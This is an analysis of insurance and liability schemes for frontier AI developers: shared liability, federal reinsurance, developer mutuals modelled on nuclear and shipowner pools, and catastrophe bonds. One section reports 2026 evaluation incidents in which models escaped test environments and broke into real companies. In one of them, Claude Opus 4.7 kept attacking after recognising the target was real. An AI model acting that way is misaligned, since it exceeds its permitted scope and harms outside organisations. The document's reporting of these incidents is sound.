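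Suppose one developer has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing the $50 billion shortfall, and a careless rival has a 1 percent chance. With equal shares, the careful developer can expect to pay $125 million a year for its rival's accidents, while the rival can expect to pay only $25 million for the careful developer's. The careful developer loses $100 million a year on average, which it might otherwise have spent on its own safety work.

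With an exhaustion trigger, this money goes to victims rather than to the careless developer. But the developer could still benefit indirectly, because business partners would have less reason to avoid it if they knew its rivals would cover their losses. Friedman replies that somebody has to bear these losses, and that it is better for the industry to do so than the public. He adds that developers who suspect a rival of becoming reckless will press it harder to stop. This is a fair answer on compensation, but the safety argument depends on the rivals having some way to apply that pressure.

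The four payers might also have less reason to prevent the accident, because they could gain the failed rival's customers. If new business were worth $5 billion to one of them, the catastrophe would cost it $7.5 billion instead of $12.5 billion, and monitoring would be worth $15 million a year to it instead of $25 million. If the new business were worth more than $12.5 billion, it would profit from the catastrophe. That seems unlikely if governments responded by restricting every developer's models, but more plausible if the public blamed one company and switched to another.

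Shared liability could also turn the other developers against the victims in court. They owe nothing unless a court holds the failed developer liable, so together they would save $50 billion if that developer won its case. They would have good reason to pay for its lawyers and to lobby for weaker liability laws. Friedman acknowledges that his proposal would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable, but he doesn't commit to a particular liability rule.

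The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states written by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from frontier models, treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity. Strict liability would leave the other developers with less to contest, as Price-Anderson does by removing most of an operator's defences.

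A second model bill from the institute, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would allow joint and several liability along the chain of companies that supply an AI product, so that a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies liable for the harm. Legislators may find Friedman's proposal harder to defend because its payers, unlike these companies, would have had no part in supplying the product.

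Reactor operators accepted a similar burden in exchange for a limit on their liability. Friedman's article offers developers no such limit. Adding one would make the law easier to pass and developers less likely to go bankrupt paying claims, but it would leave victims without full compensation after the largest catastrophes, the ones that concern him most.

### Adding public money

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, a working paper from April of that year, would divide losses among three layers:

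1. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance.
2. A pool run by the industry would absorb losses that recur but are not catastrophic.
3. Federally backed reinsurance would pay for the rare extreme events.

He draws on Price-Anderson and on public programmes for terrorism, floods and crops. He argues that this structure would stabilise the insurance market without rigid regulation, and he would use eligibility criteria to make good safety practice a condition of cover.

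Friedman wants developers to pay for one another's catastrophes, while Stetler has them share routine losses and brings in the government for catastrophes. Stetler's version is more likely to produce the money after a disaster, but it gives developers less reason to prevent one.

In the earlier example, suppose the government covered everything above the first $10 billion of the $50 billion shortfall. Each of the four payers would owe $2.5 billion instead of $12.5 billion, and monitoring would save each of them $5 million a year instead of $25 million. Their combined saving of $20 million would be less than the $60 million price of the programme, so they would no longer fund it. Monitoring would still reduce expected losses by $100 million a year, but $80 million of that would now go to taxpayers. The government would have to pay for much of the monitoring or make it a condition of the reinsurance.

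Public money does less harm to the developers' incentive to monitor one another if it covers only losses beyond what they can pay. If the four could raise only $20 billion between them, a government that covered the next $30 billion would not reduce the amount they pay. They would have the same reason to monitor as before, and the victims would be paid in full. To set the threshold accurately, officials would need to know how much each developer could raise, and developers would have an obvious reason to understate it. The NRC needs the same information about nuclear operators, so it asks them for proof every year.

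Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments often support insurance for nuclear accidents because private cover is limited. But Tran questions using public funds to underwrite private technological risk where the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines or renewable energy.

Under Price-Anderson, the government at first would have paid for most of a large accident, and the cost moved to the industry as the number of reactors grew. Legislators could plan the same transition for AI, with federal reinsurance that shrinks as developers become able to pay more. But each new reactor added another payer, while frontier AI may never have more than a handful of developers. The public share would then shrink only if those few became much richer or built up large reserves.

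## The case that insurers cannot price or reduce frontier AI risk

Trout and Friedman both expect insurers to tell careful developers from careless ones and make the careless ones improve. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt that insurers could do either. They predict that insurers will set premiums by a company's size and sector, so a company that spends more on safety won't pay less for insurance. Their main evidence is the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft. An August 2025 paper sets out this evidence at length.

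Those who doubt that insurers can price or reduce frontier AI risk are arguing against the popular idea that insurance can substitute for government regulation. Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, condensed from a 2012 law review article, argues that regulators usually have no special knowledge of what they regulate and are not paid by results. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a customer, so it should have more reason to find out what works.

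### The record of cyber insurance

In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to disclose thefts of personal data. More victims learned of the thefts and sued, and insurers began selling cover for the lawsuits. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand this market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts for them, and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could.

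The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers never worked out which precautions to reward. Companies could keep most attacks quiet unless personal data was stolen, so insurers had little information about them. Attackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge of claims for ransomware, software that locks a company's data until it pays, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

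Insurers also struggled to judge individual customers. They relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) while leaving some old accounts without it. Closer checks would have annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might obtain it. Insurers then lost some of the best evidence about which safeguards worked.

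Most cyber insurers priced cover by revenue and sector. Two retailers of the same size would pay about the same, even if one spent far more on security. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurance may even have encouraged some attacks, because ransoms paid by insurers help hackers finance new ones.

Trout defends the insurers by citing their financial results. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 cost them about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, but claims came to only 32.4 percent of that year's cyber premiums. Only about 5 percent of insurers of the largest and most complex risks paid out more than they collected in premiums between 2015 and 2017.

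These results are less impressive than they look. Trout himself treats a ratio below 40 percent as a sign that insurers may be charging too much. Insurers also protected themselves with exclusions and low limits, and their $3 billion was less than a third of the roughly $10 billion that NotPetya cost worldwide.

Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, when employees suddenly worked from home on poorly protected systems. The pandemic can't explain the ransomware claims that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019. Even if he is right about the later years, insurers had failed to anticipate a major cause of claims. He also accepts that a profitable market is weak evidence that each customer paid the right price. An insurer can collect enough in premiums to make a profit without giving any customer a reason to be more careful.

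### Why frontier AI could be harder to insure

Schwarcz and Wolff think some AI is insurable. Crashes of self-driving cars are frequent and hard to hide, so insurers could collect enough data to build a useful risk model. Misuse of a general-purpose AI model is much harder to count. If a criminal uses one to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim's insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Records of past harm also become outdated as developers replace their models.

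Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk lacks a loss record at first, and that insurers can get other data on AI more easily than they could on reactors. Nobody could cheaply melt down a reactor to study it, but testers can attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). Such tests help insurers decide whether to insure a model. They help less with setting a price, because they show what a model can do but not how often somebody will make it do so or how much damage will follow.

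An insurer would also struggle to judge how careful a developer is. *Investigating an Insurance for AI Startup*, which considered founding an AI insurer, rejected frontier developers as customers, partly because they understood the risk so much better than an insurer would. Car insurers can solve this problem with a device that records how a customer drives. Trout cites a US study in which drivers who accepted monitoring were safer to begin with and then became 30 percent safer. No comparable device would show an insurer that a developer's managers had ignored a worrying test result.

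One statistic that Schwarcz and Wolff cite as a sign of how hard AI is to secure weakens their argument. In a 2025 IBM study, 13 percent of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those had no proper controls on who could access their AI systems. This also suggests that many companies were missing a basic precaution that an insurer could easily demand. Frontier developers are less likely to lack such controls.

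An insurer that knew how to make a developer safer might still not profit from doing so. Trout attributes this point to Schwarcz and another legal scholar, Kenneth Abraham, who together criticised regulation by insurance in 2022. Suppose an insurer could spend $15 million on a programme that reduced a developer's expected losses by $10 million a year for three years, or $30 million in total. If the policy lasted only one year, a rival could win the developer's business at renewal by offering a lower premium that reflected the reduced risk. The first insurer would then have spent $15 million to save $10 million.

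Sceptics also argue that much of what insurers do only restores the care that customers stopped taking once they had cover. Abraham and Schwarcz say that a deductible, for example, is a part of the loss that the customer hasn't insured. Trout thinks they overlook how much a small deductible can change behaviour. But a firm that is careful only because of its deductible would have been at least as careful without insurance.

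Finally, insurers tend to exclude the disasters that matter most for frontier AI. Companies depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers, so one failure could produce claims from a large share of a cyber insurer's customers. Many cyber insurers responded by excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar exclusions for AI because many businesses use the same few models.

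### What insurers can do without accurate prices

An insurer that can't tell exactly how safe a customer is can still refuse to cover it unless it takes certain precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that insurers now agree on a few such requirements and, with help from cloud companies, continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire. This weakens the sceptics' account of cyber insurance, but Trout gives no figures on whether attacks have fallen as a result.

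Trout suggests that insurers require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system reads. An insurer could test this protection repeatedly. It would find it harder to write a policy condition that stopped a model from deceiving its testers or helping with a biological weapon. Schwarcz and Wolff say that experts agree on little beyond the general value of audits, transparency and testing. A requirement to "test for dangerous capabilities" might therefore produce paperwork without making models safer, unless the insurer had its own view of what makes a good test.

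Some evidence suggests that insurance can work better for rare disasters than for routine accidents. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance. Cover for frequent, minor pollution seemed to make firms less careful, or at best slightly more careful, while cover for severe events such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seemed to reduce harm. These findings may not carry over to frontier AI, because inspectors can check a storage tank for leaks and regulators have known for decades what a sound tank looks like.

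Trout also replies that crude prices can still discourage developers from deploying AI too widely. Suppose a developer could earn $50 million a year by selling its agents to more customers, but this would add $60 million a year to the expected cost of catastrophes. If its premium rose by $60 million a year as its customer base grew, it would not expand.

Now suppose that $10 million of extra controls would reduce the added risk from $60 million to $20 million. Expanding with the controls would be worth $20 million a year to society. But a premium based only on size would still rise by $60 million, so the developer would neither expand nor buy the controls. Crude pricing can reduce risky activity, but it also reduces safe activity and gives developers no reason to make the activity safer.

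The effect might also be small, because the largest developers could easily afford a premium of $200 million, or 10 percent of the limit, for $2 billion of cover. Such a premium would slow them down only if the insurer raised it steeply with each major expansion. Trout thinks, however, that insurers might demand more than 10 percent for catastrophic AI risks, or refuse to cover them.

### Earlier catastrophes that insurers priced well or badly

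Trout compares how insurers handled other risks for which they had little data.

| Insurance | What insurers did beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability | Inspected plants and planned for rare accidents | Cover stayed available and profitable |
| Life insurance in a pandemic | Modelled epidemics and held capital for them | Insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well |
| Terrorism before September 2001 | Included it in commercial policies at no extra charge | Insurers lost $32.5 billion and quickly cut back cover |
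| Business interruption in a pandemic | Often assumed that their wording excluded it | Courts ruled against insurers, which lost heavily |

After September 11, 2001, the price Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well with risks they knowingly cover, even when the probability is very uncertain, and badly with risks they haven't thought about.

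His best example is a 1981 study of nuclear premiums, which found that insurers were charging as if each reactor would suffer serious core damage once in every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report of 1975 had estimated once in every 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

For the 80 large reactors that the United States had in 1982, the insurers' figure implies one damaged core every five years, while the government's figure implies one every 250 years. Core damage has been far rarer than once every five years since then, perhaps because plants became safer, as Trout says they did. Premiums also normally include expenses and an extra charge for uncertainty, so unless the 1981 study subtracted these, it may have overstated how many accidents the insurers expected. The comparison shows that insurers were less complacent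 than the government, but it doesn't show that they could forecast accidents precisely.

American Nuclear Insurers is better evidence against Schwarcz and Wolff. It inspects each plant and adds a surcharge to the premium if the plant rates poorly. Its ratings correlate with the reports of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. A specialised insurer can therefore base prices on safety if it can inspect what it insures and knows what to look for.

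Trout's distinction between risks that insurers considered and risks that they overlooked is less clear than it seems, because insurers knew about some risks but did not take them seriously enough to charge for them. Terrorists had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, yet US insurers had hardly reacted. Property insurers failed to plan for pandemics, although life insurers held capital for them.

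A policy that names specific AI catastrophes would avoid that mistake, since the insurer would have to price each one. But the successful lines had other advantages. Life insurers could study past epidemics, and nuclear insurers could inspect the same reactor for decades. Insurers of frontier AI can do neither, and its risks could change substantially with each new model. It can also cause indirect losses in more ways, like those that surprised insurers in the pandemic.

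On balance, frontier AI is currently closer to the lines that insurers misjudged, especially under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout himself warns that these policies expose insurers to catastrophic losses they haven't charged for.

A policy limit makes the risk easier to price. If the insurer can owe at most $2 billion, it doesn't have to know whether a disaster would cost $3 billion or $300 billion, only how often one would cost at least $2 billion. But the limit doesn't protect victims, because, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out, a large enough disaster would exhaust any plausible policy and bankrupt the developer.

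### What a developer-owned mutual would change

A mutual would answer two of the sceptics' objections better than a commercial insurer would. It could borrow its members' engineers, as Trout suggests, and if it had no competitors, it could keep the benefit of its safety work. In the earlier example, it would spend $15 million and save the full $30 million.

Cyber insurers' checks stayed superficial because clients who disliked a strict inspection could switch to another insurer. A member of an AI mutual couldn't simply do that, but it could vote for a board that asked fewer questions. The mutual would probably also want a disclaimer like Nuclear Electric's, because courts can hold an insurer liable if it takes on serious safety work and does it badly.

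A mutual couldn't create a loss record. Suppose five developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of one were constant and the same for each developer, those 50 years of combined experience would let an insurer be 95 percent confident only that the chance was below about 5.8 percent. To be equally confident that it was below 1 percent, the insurer would need the five developers to operate for about 60 years in total without a catastrophe. The premium depends on this chance, since the expected yearly payout on a $2 billion policy is $20 million at 1 percent and $116 million at 5.8 percent.

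Members would therefore have to rely on judgement, and they might disagree widely. If one member put the yearly chance of a full payout at 0.1 percent and another at 5 percent, their estimates of the expected yearly payout on each $2 billion policy would be $2 million and $100 million. They could avoid the argument by paying mostly after losses, as Oil Insurance's members do, but that would defeat Trout's aim of making developers pay in advance.

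Outside investors could help set the price. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) argues that traditional insurance can't handle extreme AI risks and proposes catastrophe bonds to cover them. If a mutual sold such bonds, investors would have their own money at stake, so the interest they demanded would show how large they thought the risk was. They would have no more loss data than the mutual, but less reason than its members to want a low estimate.

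Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report AI incidents and to audit and test their systems. The United States didn't pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks until 2022, twenty years after California's law on data theft. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay on the hope that insurers would collect the information. They concede that regulators would also find it difficult to decide which safeguards to require.

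Reporting rules would help a mutual too, particularly if they covered near misses. Five developers might go decades without a catastrophe, but they could have dozens of smaller incidents a year in which an agent exceeded its permissions or a safeguard failed. A mutual could require members to report these incidents as a condition of cover. It would then know whether they were becoming more or less common, even if it couldn't say how many to expect for each catastrophe.

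## Whether a handful of AI developers could pool their losses

A mutual of frontier AI developers might have too few members, even if it could measure each member's risk exactly. Pooling works best when many members of similar size face losses that rarely coincide. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, and some are far richer than others. They also use similar methods and some of the same suppliers, so their losses could coincide.

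### How much risk a small pool removes

Suppose n developers of equal size split their losses equally. Each developer's yearly loss has the same standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies around its average. The correlation between any two developers' losses is r, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

If each developer's loss has variance s², the pool's total loss has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Each member bears one nth of the total, so its share has that variance divided by n². Taking the square root gives the standard deviation of a member's share as a fraction of what it would face alone:

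√[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

| | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | 45% | 53% | 77% |
| 50 members | 14% | 34% | 71% |

If five developers with unrelated losses pooled them, the variation each faces would fall by more than half, though the average cost would stay the same. A pool of fifty would reduce the variation much further. But if the correlation between their losses were 0.5, each developer in a pool of five would still face 77 percent of the variation it would face alone. Expanding the pool to fifty would only reduce that to 71 percent, which is about as low as it could go with any number of members.

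A correlation of 0.5 would be extreme for rare catastrophes. If each developer has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, that correlation means that when one developer has a catastrophe, each of the others has about a 50 percent chance of one in the same year. At a correlation of 0.1, that chance is about 11 percent. Nobody knows the true correlation, since no frontier developer has yet had a catastrophe.

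The standard deviation also understates how much a small pool can help its members. A developer on its own might face a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 billion. In a pool of five with unrelated losses, it would face a 5 percent chance of a bill that would usually be $2 billion. Its expected cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but the pool replaces a loss that could ruin it with a more frequent one that it could probably survive. Pooling doesn't help in a year when all five have a catastrophe, because each would pay $10 billion, as it would have alone.

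### What five developers could raise

Suppose five developers each pay a mutual $200 million a year, and the mutual can assess each of them for up to ten times its annual premium, as Nuclear Electric can. Each member could then owe up to $2 billion after a loss. The mutual could raise up to $10 billion in total, or $8 billion if the member at fault were insolvent. It would also have any savings from earlier premiums.

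At the top of Trout's price range, that premium would buy the $2 billion of cover he wants, and the mutual could fund it. If one member caused a $2 billion loss and then failed, the other four would owe $500 million each. But if all five members had losses of at least $2 billion in the same year, the mutual would collect $2 billion from each member and pay the same amount back.

The total depends heavily on the premium. Reti and Weil think a frontier developer might pay about $10 million a year to protect itself against extreme risks. If five members paid that premium and the mutual had the same right to assess each of them ten times its premium, it could raise only $500 million after a loss. Members that vote for low premiums also limit what they could owe one another, unless they agree to a higher multiple.

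Eight billion dollars is a lot compared with most claims against AI companies so far, and more than five times Anthropic's copyright settlement. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $110 million from Google because Google's AI search summaries included a lawsuit that didn't exist. The mutual could cover dozens of awards that size.

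It is much less impressive compared with a catastrophe. A faulty CrowdStrike software update in July 2024, which did not involve AI, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. To cover the $50 billion shortfall in the earlier example, each of the four surviving members would owe more than sixty times its annual premium.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a mutual is a promising answer to the shortage of cover, partly because commercial insurers and reinsurers probably won't supply most of the money. It estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private markets without exceeding their capacity, and that larger ones would be almost uninsurable. A mutual of five developers would need much higher premiums, or a much higher multiple, to reach even the lower end of that range.

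Anthropic could afford a $2 billion assessment after its share offering. But it was running at a small operating loss, so the money would come from investors, who might be unwilling to provide more after a frightening accident.

### Test incidents with a common cause

In the summer of 2026, three rival developers found that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. It builds simulated computer networks for testing models' hacking skills.

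Anthropic looked for similar incidents after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to real systems. All six runs involved Irregular's test environment, and they affected three organisations.

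Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain, and Claude attacked the real company.

OpenAI had a very similar accident. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that Irregular's misconfigured environment had internet access and that a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports that Meta also blamed a configuration error by Irregular when its Muse Spark 1.1 model breached an outside company. Irregular said there had been no "sandbox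 escape" and that no issues remained open, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

The Hugging Face break-in had a different cause. According to OpenAI (2026), it happened during an internal test in an environment without direct internet access. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a program that stored software packages. But OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic had also run its tests without its standard safeguards. Developers that test dangerous capabilities in similar ways can have similar accidents even when they share no supplier.

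These incidents are good evidence that one mistake can affect several developers, but weak evidence that large losses would coincide, because the known damage was small. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

After the same kind of mistake, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack once its reasoning had identified the target as real, whereas an unreleased research model stopped at that point. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Still, if models respond differently to the same fault, the developers' losses won't be perfectly correlated.

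Accidents that happen months apart may still lead to claims at the same time. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it found them only in late July, when another company's disclosure prompted it to look. A mutual that paid claims according to when members discovered the accidents could therefore receive several months' worth of claims within weeks.

The mutual would also have to decide whether one contractor's mistake that affected three members was one event or three. If it had a shared limit for each event, as Nuclear Electric does, treating the mistake as one event could leave the three members with less to claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to consider stating in the contract what makes several losses count as one.

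A mutual could at least reduce the correlation in losses that comes from members sharing a contractor. It could check the contractor's test environments once for all its members, or keep members from all relying on the same contractor.

### Other causes that developers share

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 percent of AI model deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A flaw in one popular model could therefore lead to thousands of claims at once. AI Central reports that this worries insurers more than a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, which Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks they could absorb.

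This concentration is a problem mainly for insurers of the businesses that use AI. For a mutual of developers, the same failure would be one very large loss at one member. That loss would exhaust the policy limit but would not by itself make the other members' losses more likely. Businesses might switch to another developer's model, which would leave the other members with more income to pay their assessments.

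Causes of loss that affect several models are a greater risk to a mutual of developers. Researchers have found universal jailbreaks, instructions that get around the safeguards of many models, so one attacker could misuse several members' products in the same way. Attackers could also plant harmful material in data that several developers use for training, or exploit a flaw in a widely used method of connecting models to other software. Three cloud companies supply about 60 percent of the computing services that AI agents run on, and a successful attack on one of them could disrupt several developers.

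So far researchers have only demonstrated attacks of this kind, and none has caused a major loss. Developers also replace much of their software every few months, which limits how long a shared flaw can last. But new capabilities can increase every developer's risk even if no model has a flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers with a similar model could threaten all developers at once.

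A court ruling could cause correlated losses without any new accident. If an appeal court held developers liable for a kind of harm that several developers' models had already caused, claims against them all would become more valuable on the same day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes the near collapse of parts of the US liability insurance market in the 1980s partly to unexpected changes in legal doctrine.

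Lawsuits over copyright and chatbots may be the most likely source of losses that hit several developers at once, because plaintiffs object to things that more than one developer has done. Hindustan Times mentions suits over copyright violations in the training of models and over harm caused by chatbots. If five developers each had to pay $1.5 billion for similar copyright violations, a mutual would not reduce what any of them owed, but it could let them spread the payments over several years.

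Finally, a catastrophe could reduce members' ability to pay. Reti and Weil expect that an event serious enough to trigger a payout would probably make AI companies' share prices fall sharply. The other members would then be billed while their own share prices were down. By contrast, most of the oil companies in Oil Insurance had extra income after the 2005 hurricanes.

### Rich members and poor members

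The pooling formula assumes equal members. Suppose one of five developers accounts for half of the pool's risk and the other four for an eighth each, and each pays in proportion to its risk. If their losses are unrelated, pooling reduces the standard deviation to 56 percent of what each would face alone, compared with 45 percent for five equal members. This pool spreads risk about as well as a pool of three equal developers would.

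The largest companies also have the least reason to join. *Investigating an Insurance for AI Startup* argued that frontier developers are so large that they mostly do not need outside insurance. Alphabet could pay a $2 billion claim itself. If it joined the mutual, it would gain cover it hardly needed and could owe up to $2 billion for its rivals' accidents.

The other members would need Alphabet most, because it could probably still pay after a disaster. If Alphabet and Meta stayed out of a five-member mutual, the remaining three could raise $6 billion after a loss, or $4 billion if the member at fault were insolvent. An insurance mandate that barred companies from using their own captive insurers, as Trout proposes, would give the large companies a reason to join. Without a mandate, they might leave after the first big bill, as roughly a quarter of Oil Insurance's members did after the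 2005 hurricanes.

Start-ups might want to join but fail to qualify. Under a credit rule like Nuclear Electric's, a developer without an investment-grade rating might have to provide a bank's letter of credit for its maximum assessment of $2 billion. The bank would charge a fee and might ask for collateral that the developer needed to finance its computing.

A mutual that waived the credit rule would rely on start-ups to pay during a crisis in their own industry. If two of the four surviving members couldn't pay, the $8 billion would fall to $4 billion.

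The mutual could instead sell start-ups less cover, as Oil Insurance did for smaller companies. A developer with a $500 million limit might pay a quarter of the full premium and owe a quarter of the full assessment. Lower limits work well for property insurance, because a small oil company has less to lose in a fire than a large one. But a small developer's model might do as much harm to outsiders as a large developer's, so a lower limit would leave more of its victims without compensation.

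### How shipowners pool their liability

Shipowners are the closest working example of competitors that pool their liability to third parties. An 1854 British law exposed them to new claims over injured crew and passengers and over damage to other people's property. Traditional marine insurers did not want such large and unpredictable risks, so shipowners founded their own mutual in 1855, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026).

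Twelve of these protection and indemnity clubs now belong to the International Group, which covers about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going shipping by tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). Shipowners sit on each club's board, and professional managers run the club. If an owner does not meet safety requirements, the club can charge it more or refuse to cover it.

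The clubs refer to premiums as "calls". West P&I, one of the twelve, estimates what each member will owe for the year and collects it in four equal instalments. It aims to break even on its insurance and charges more to members with bad claims records. If a year turns out worse than expected, a club can make a further call on the members it insured that year.

An owner that leaves can end its liability for further calls by paying a release call. West P&I set this at 15 percent for the 2026/27 policy year, so an owner whose call for the year was $1 million would pay about $150,000 to leave. The club bears the risk that claims turn out higher. Oil Insurance instead charges departing members their share of losses that have already happened. A release call would be hard to set for an AI mutual, because claims might appear years after a member had left and nobody could estimate them well.

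Each club pays the first part of a claim itself, and all twelve share the next part. Together they buy reinsurance for the rest. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) gives the current amounts.

| Part of one claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly commercial reinsurers |
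| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate policy |

If a collision led to $600 million of claims against one shipowner, the owner's club would pay $10 million, the twelve clubs would share $90 million, and the reinsurance programme would provide the other $500 million. The clubs keep some of the reinsured risk through Hydra, a Bermuda insurer they own. According to the International Group of P&I Clubs, this lets them retain premiums that would otherwise go to commercial reinsurers.

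The clubs have agreed to share the cost of claims that exceed the reinsurance, up to a total that Afroze puts at about $9 billion.

The cost of the reinsurance depends on a ship's type and size. In 2026 it is about $315,000 for a passenger ship of 100,000 gross tons and about $58,000 for a dry cargo ship of the same size. The clubs adjust these rates according to each category's past claims. For 2026 they raised the rate for container ships by 15 percent and cut the rate for tankers that carry heavier oils by 8 percent.

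The clubs regularly share large claims. Corrigan (2025), in *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27*, reports that shared claims rose again in 2024/25 and 2025/26 after two quieter years. Nuclear Electric has not used its right to assess its members, so the clubs' record is much better evidence that competitors will pay for one another's accidents.

Yet the clubs share only the first $100 million of a claim, about 4 percent of a $2.35 billion loss, and rely on reinsurers for most of the rest. AI developers lack similar backing because insurers are reluctant to accept their risks. With it, five developers would need only modest assessments.

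Reinsurers have also limited their exposure to correlated losses among shipowners. In 2022 they imposed annual limits on large claims from malicious cyberattacks and pandemics. For 2024/25 they covered such claims up to $750 million each with no annual limit, but offered at most $1.35 billion a year for the parts of cyber claims above that amount. The shipowners' clubs agreed to share any remaining losses, so their members' cover did not change. They could do this because they represent most of the world's merchant fleet. Reinsurers would probably want similar limits for AI, and five developers would be much less able to cover the remaining losses.

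### A proposal to copy the clubs

Afroze proposes similar pools that would each include both companies that supply AI systems and companies that use them. The first three would cover financial services, healthcare, and hiring and other personnel decisions. Membership would be compulsory for companies above a certain size, such as those that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year.

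Each member's contribution would depend on its safety practices and on how many people its systems affected. A person harmed by an AI system could claim directly from the pool without proving that anyone was at fault. The pool would then try to recover the money from any member whose negligence had caused the harm, which would preserve some of the members' incentive to be careful.

Each pool would pay up to $50 million of a claim itself. All the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million and would buy reinsurance for anything above that. Afroze also wants a law that protects the pools from some antitrust claims, since competitors would be agreeing on prices and safety standards.

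Including the users of AI would solve the shortage of members, because an insurance pool for hiring could include thousands of employers. Compulsory membership would also stop careful companies from staying out and leaving the pool with the careless ones. However, Afroze suggests starting with voluntary membership, so the first pools could attract mainly careless companies.

Losses would still not be independent with the larger membership, because banks, hospitals and employers may all use systems built on the same three developers' models. A fault in one model could produce claims in every pool at once, and sharing losses between the pools would then help little. The $500 million that the pools could share is also far less than the losses from the catastrophes that concern Trout and Friedman. Afroze's pools seem better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as a hiring system that wrongly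 rejects thousands of applicants.

### Catastrophe bonds above the pool

A mutual that cannot buy enough reinsurance could seek money from investors instead. Reti and Weil propose that developers do this with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

To issue a catastrophe bond, a developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum, called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. A mutual could issue such a bond on behalf of all its members to pay for losses beyond what they could raise themselves.

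Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. They expect investors to demand a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, which would cover that loss and add four to six times as much for taking such an uncertain risk. Investors in past catastrophe bonds usually received a multiple of about two to five.

If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, helped by regulation, more participants and growing investor confidence.

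At the upper figure, bonds would raise the amount the mutual could pay after one member's insolvency from $8 billion to $13 billion. The coupons would cost $500 million to $700 million a year, or $100 million to $140 million for each of five members. They should be lower if the bonds paid out only after the mutual had used up its own $8 billion, because investors would lose their money less often.

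The main advantage of a bond is that investors hand over the money before any accident, so it would still be available if every member were insolvent. An assessment is only a promise by members to pay, and several might break it after a disaster that damaged the whole industry.

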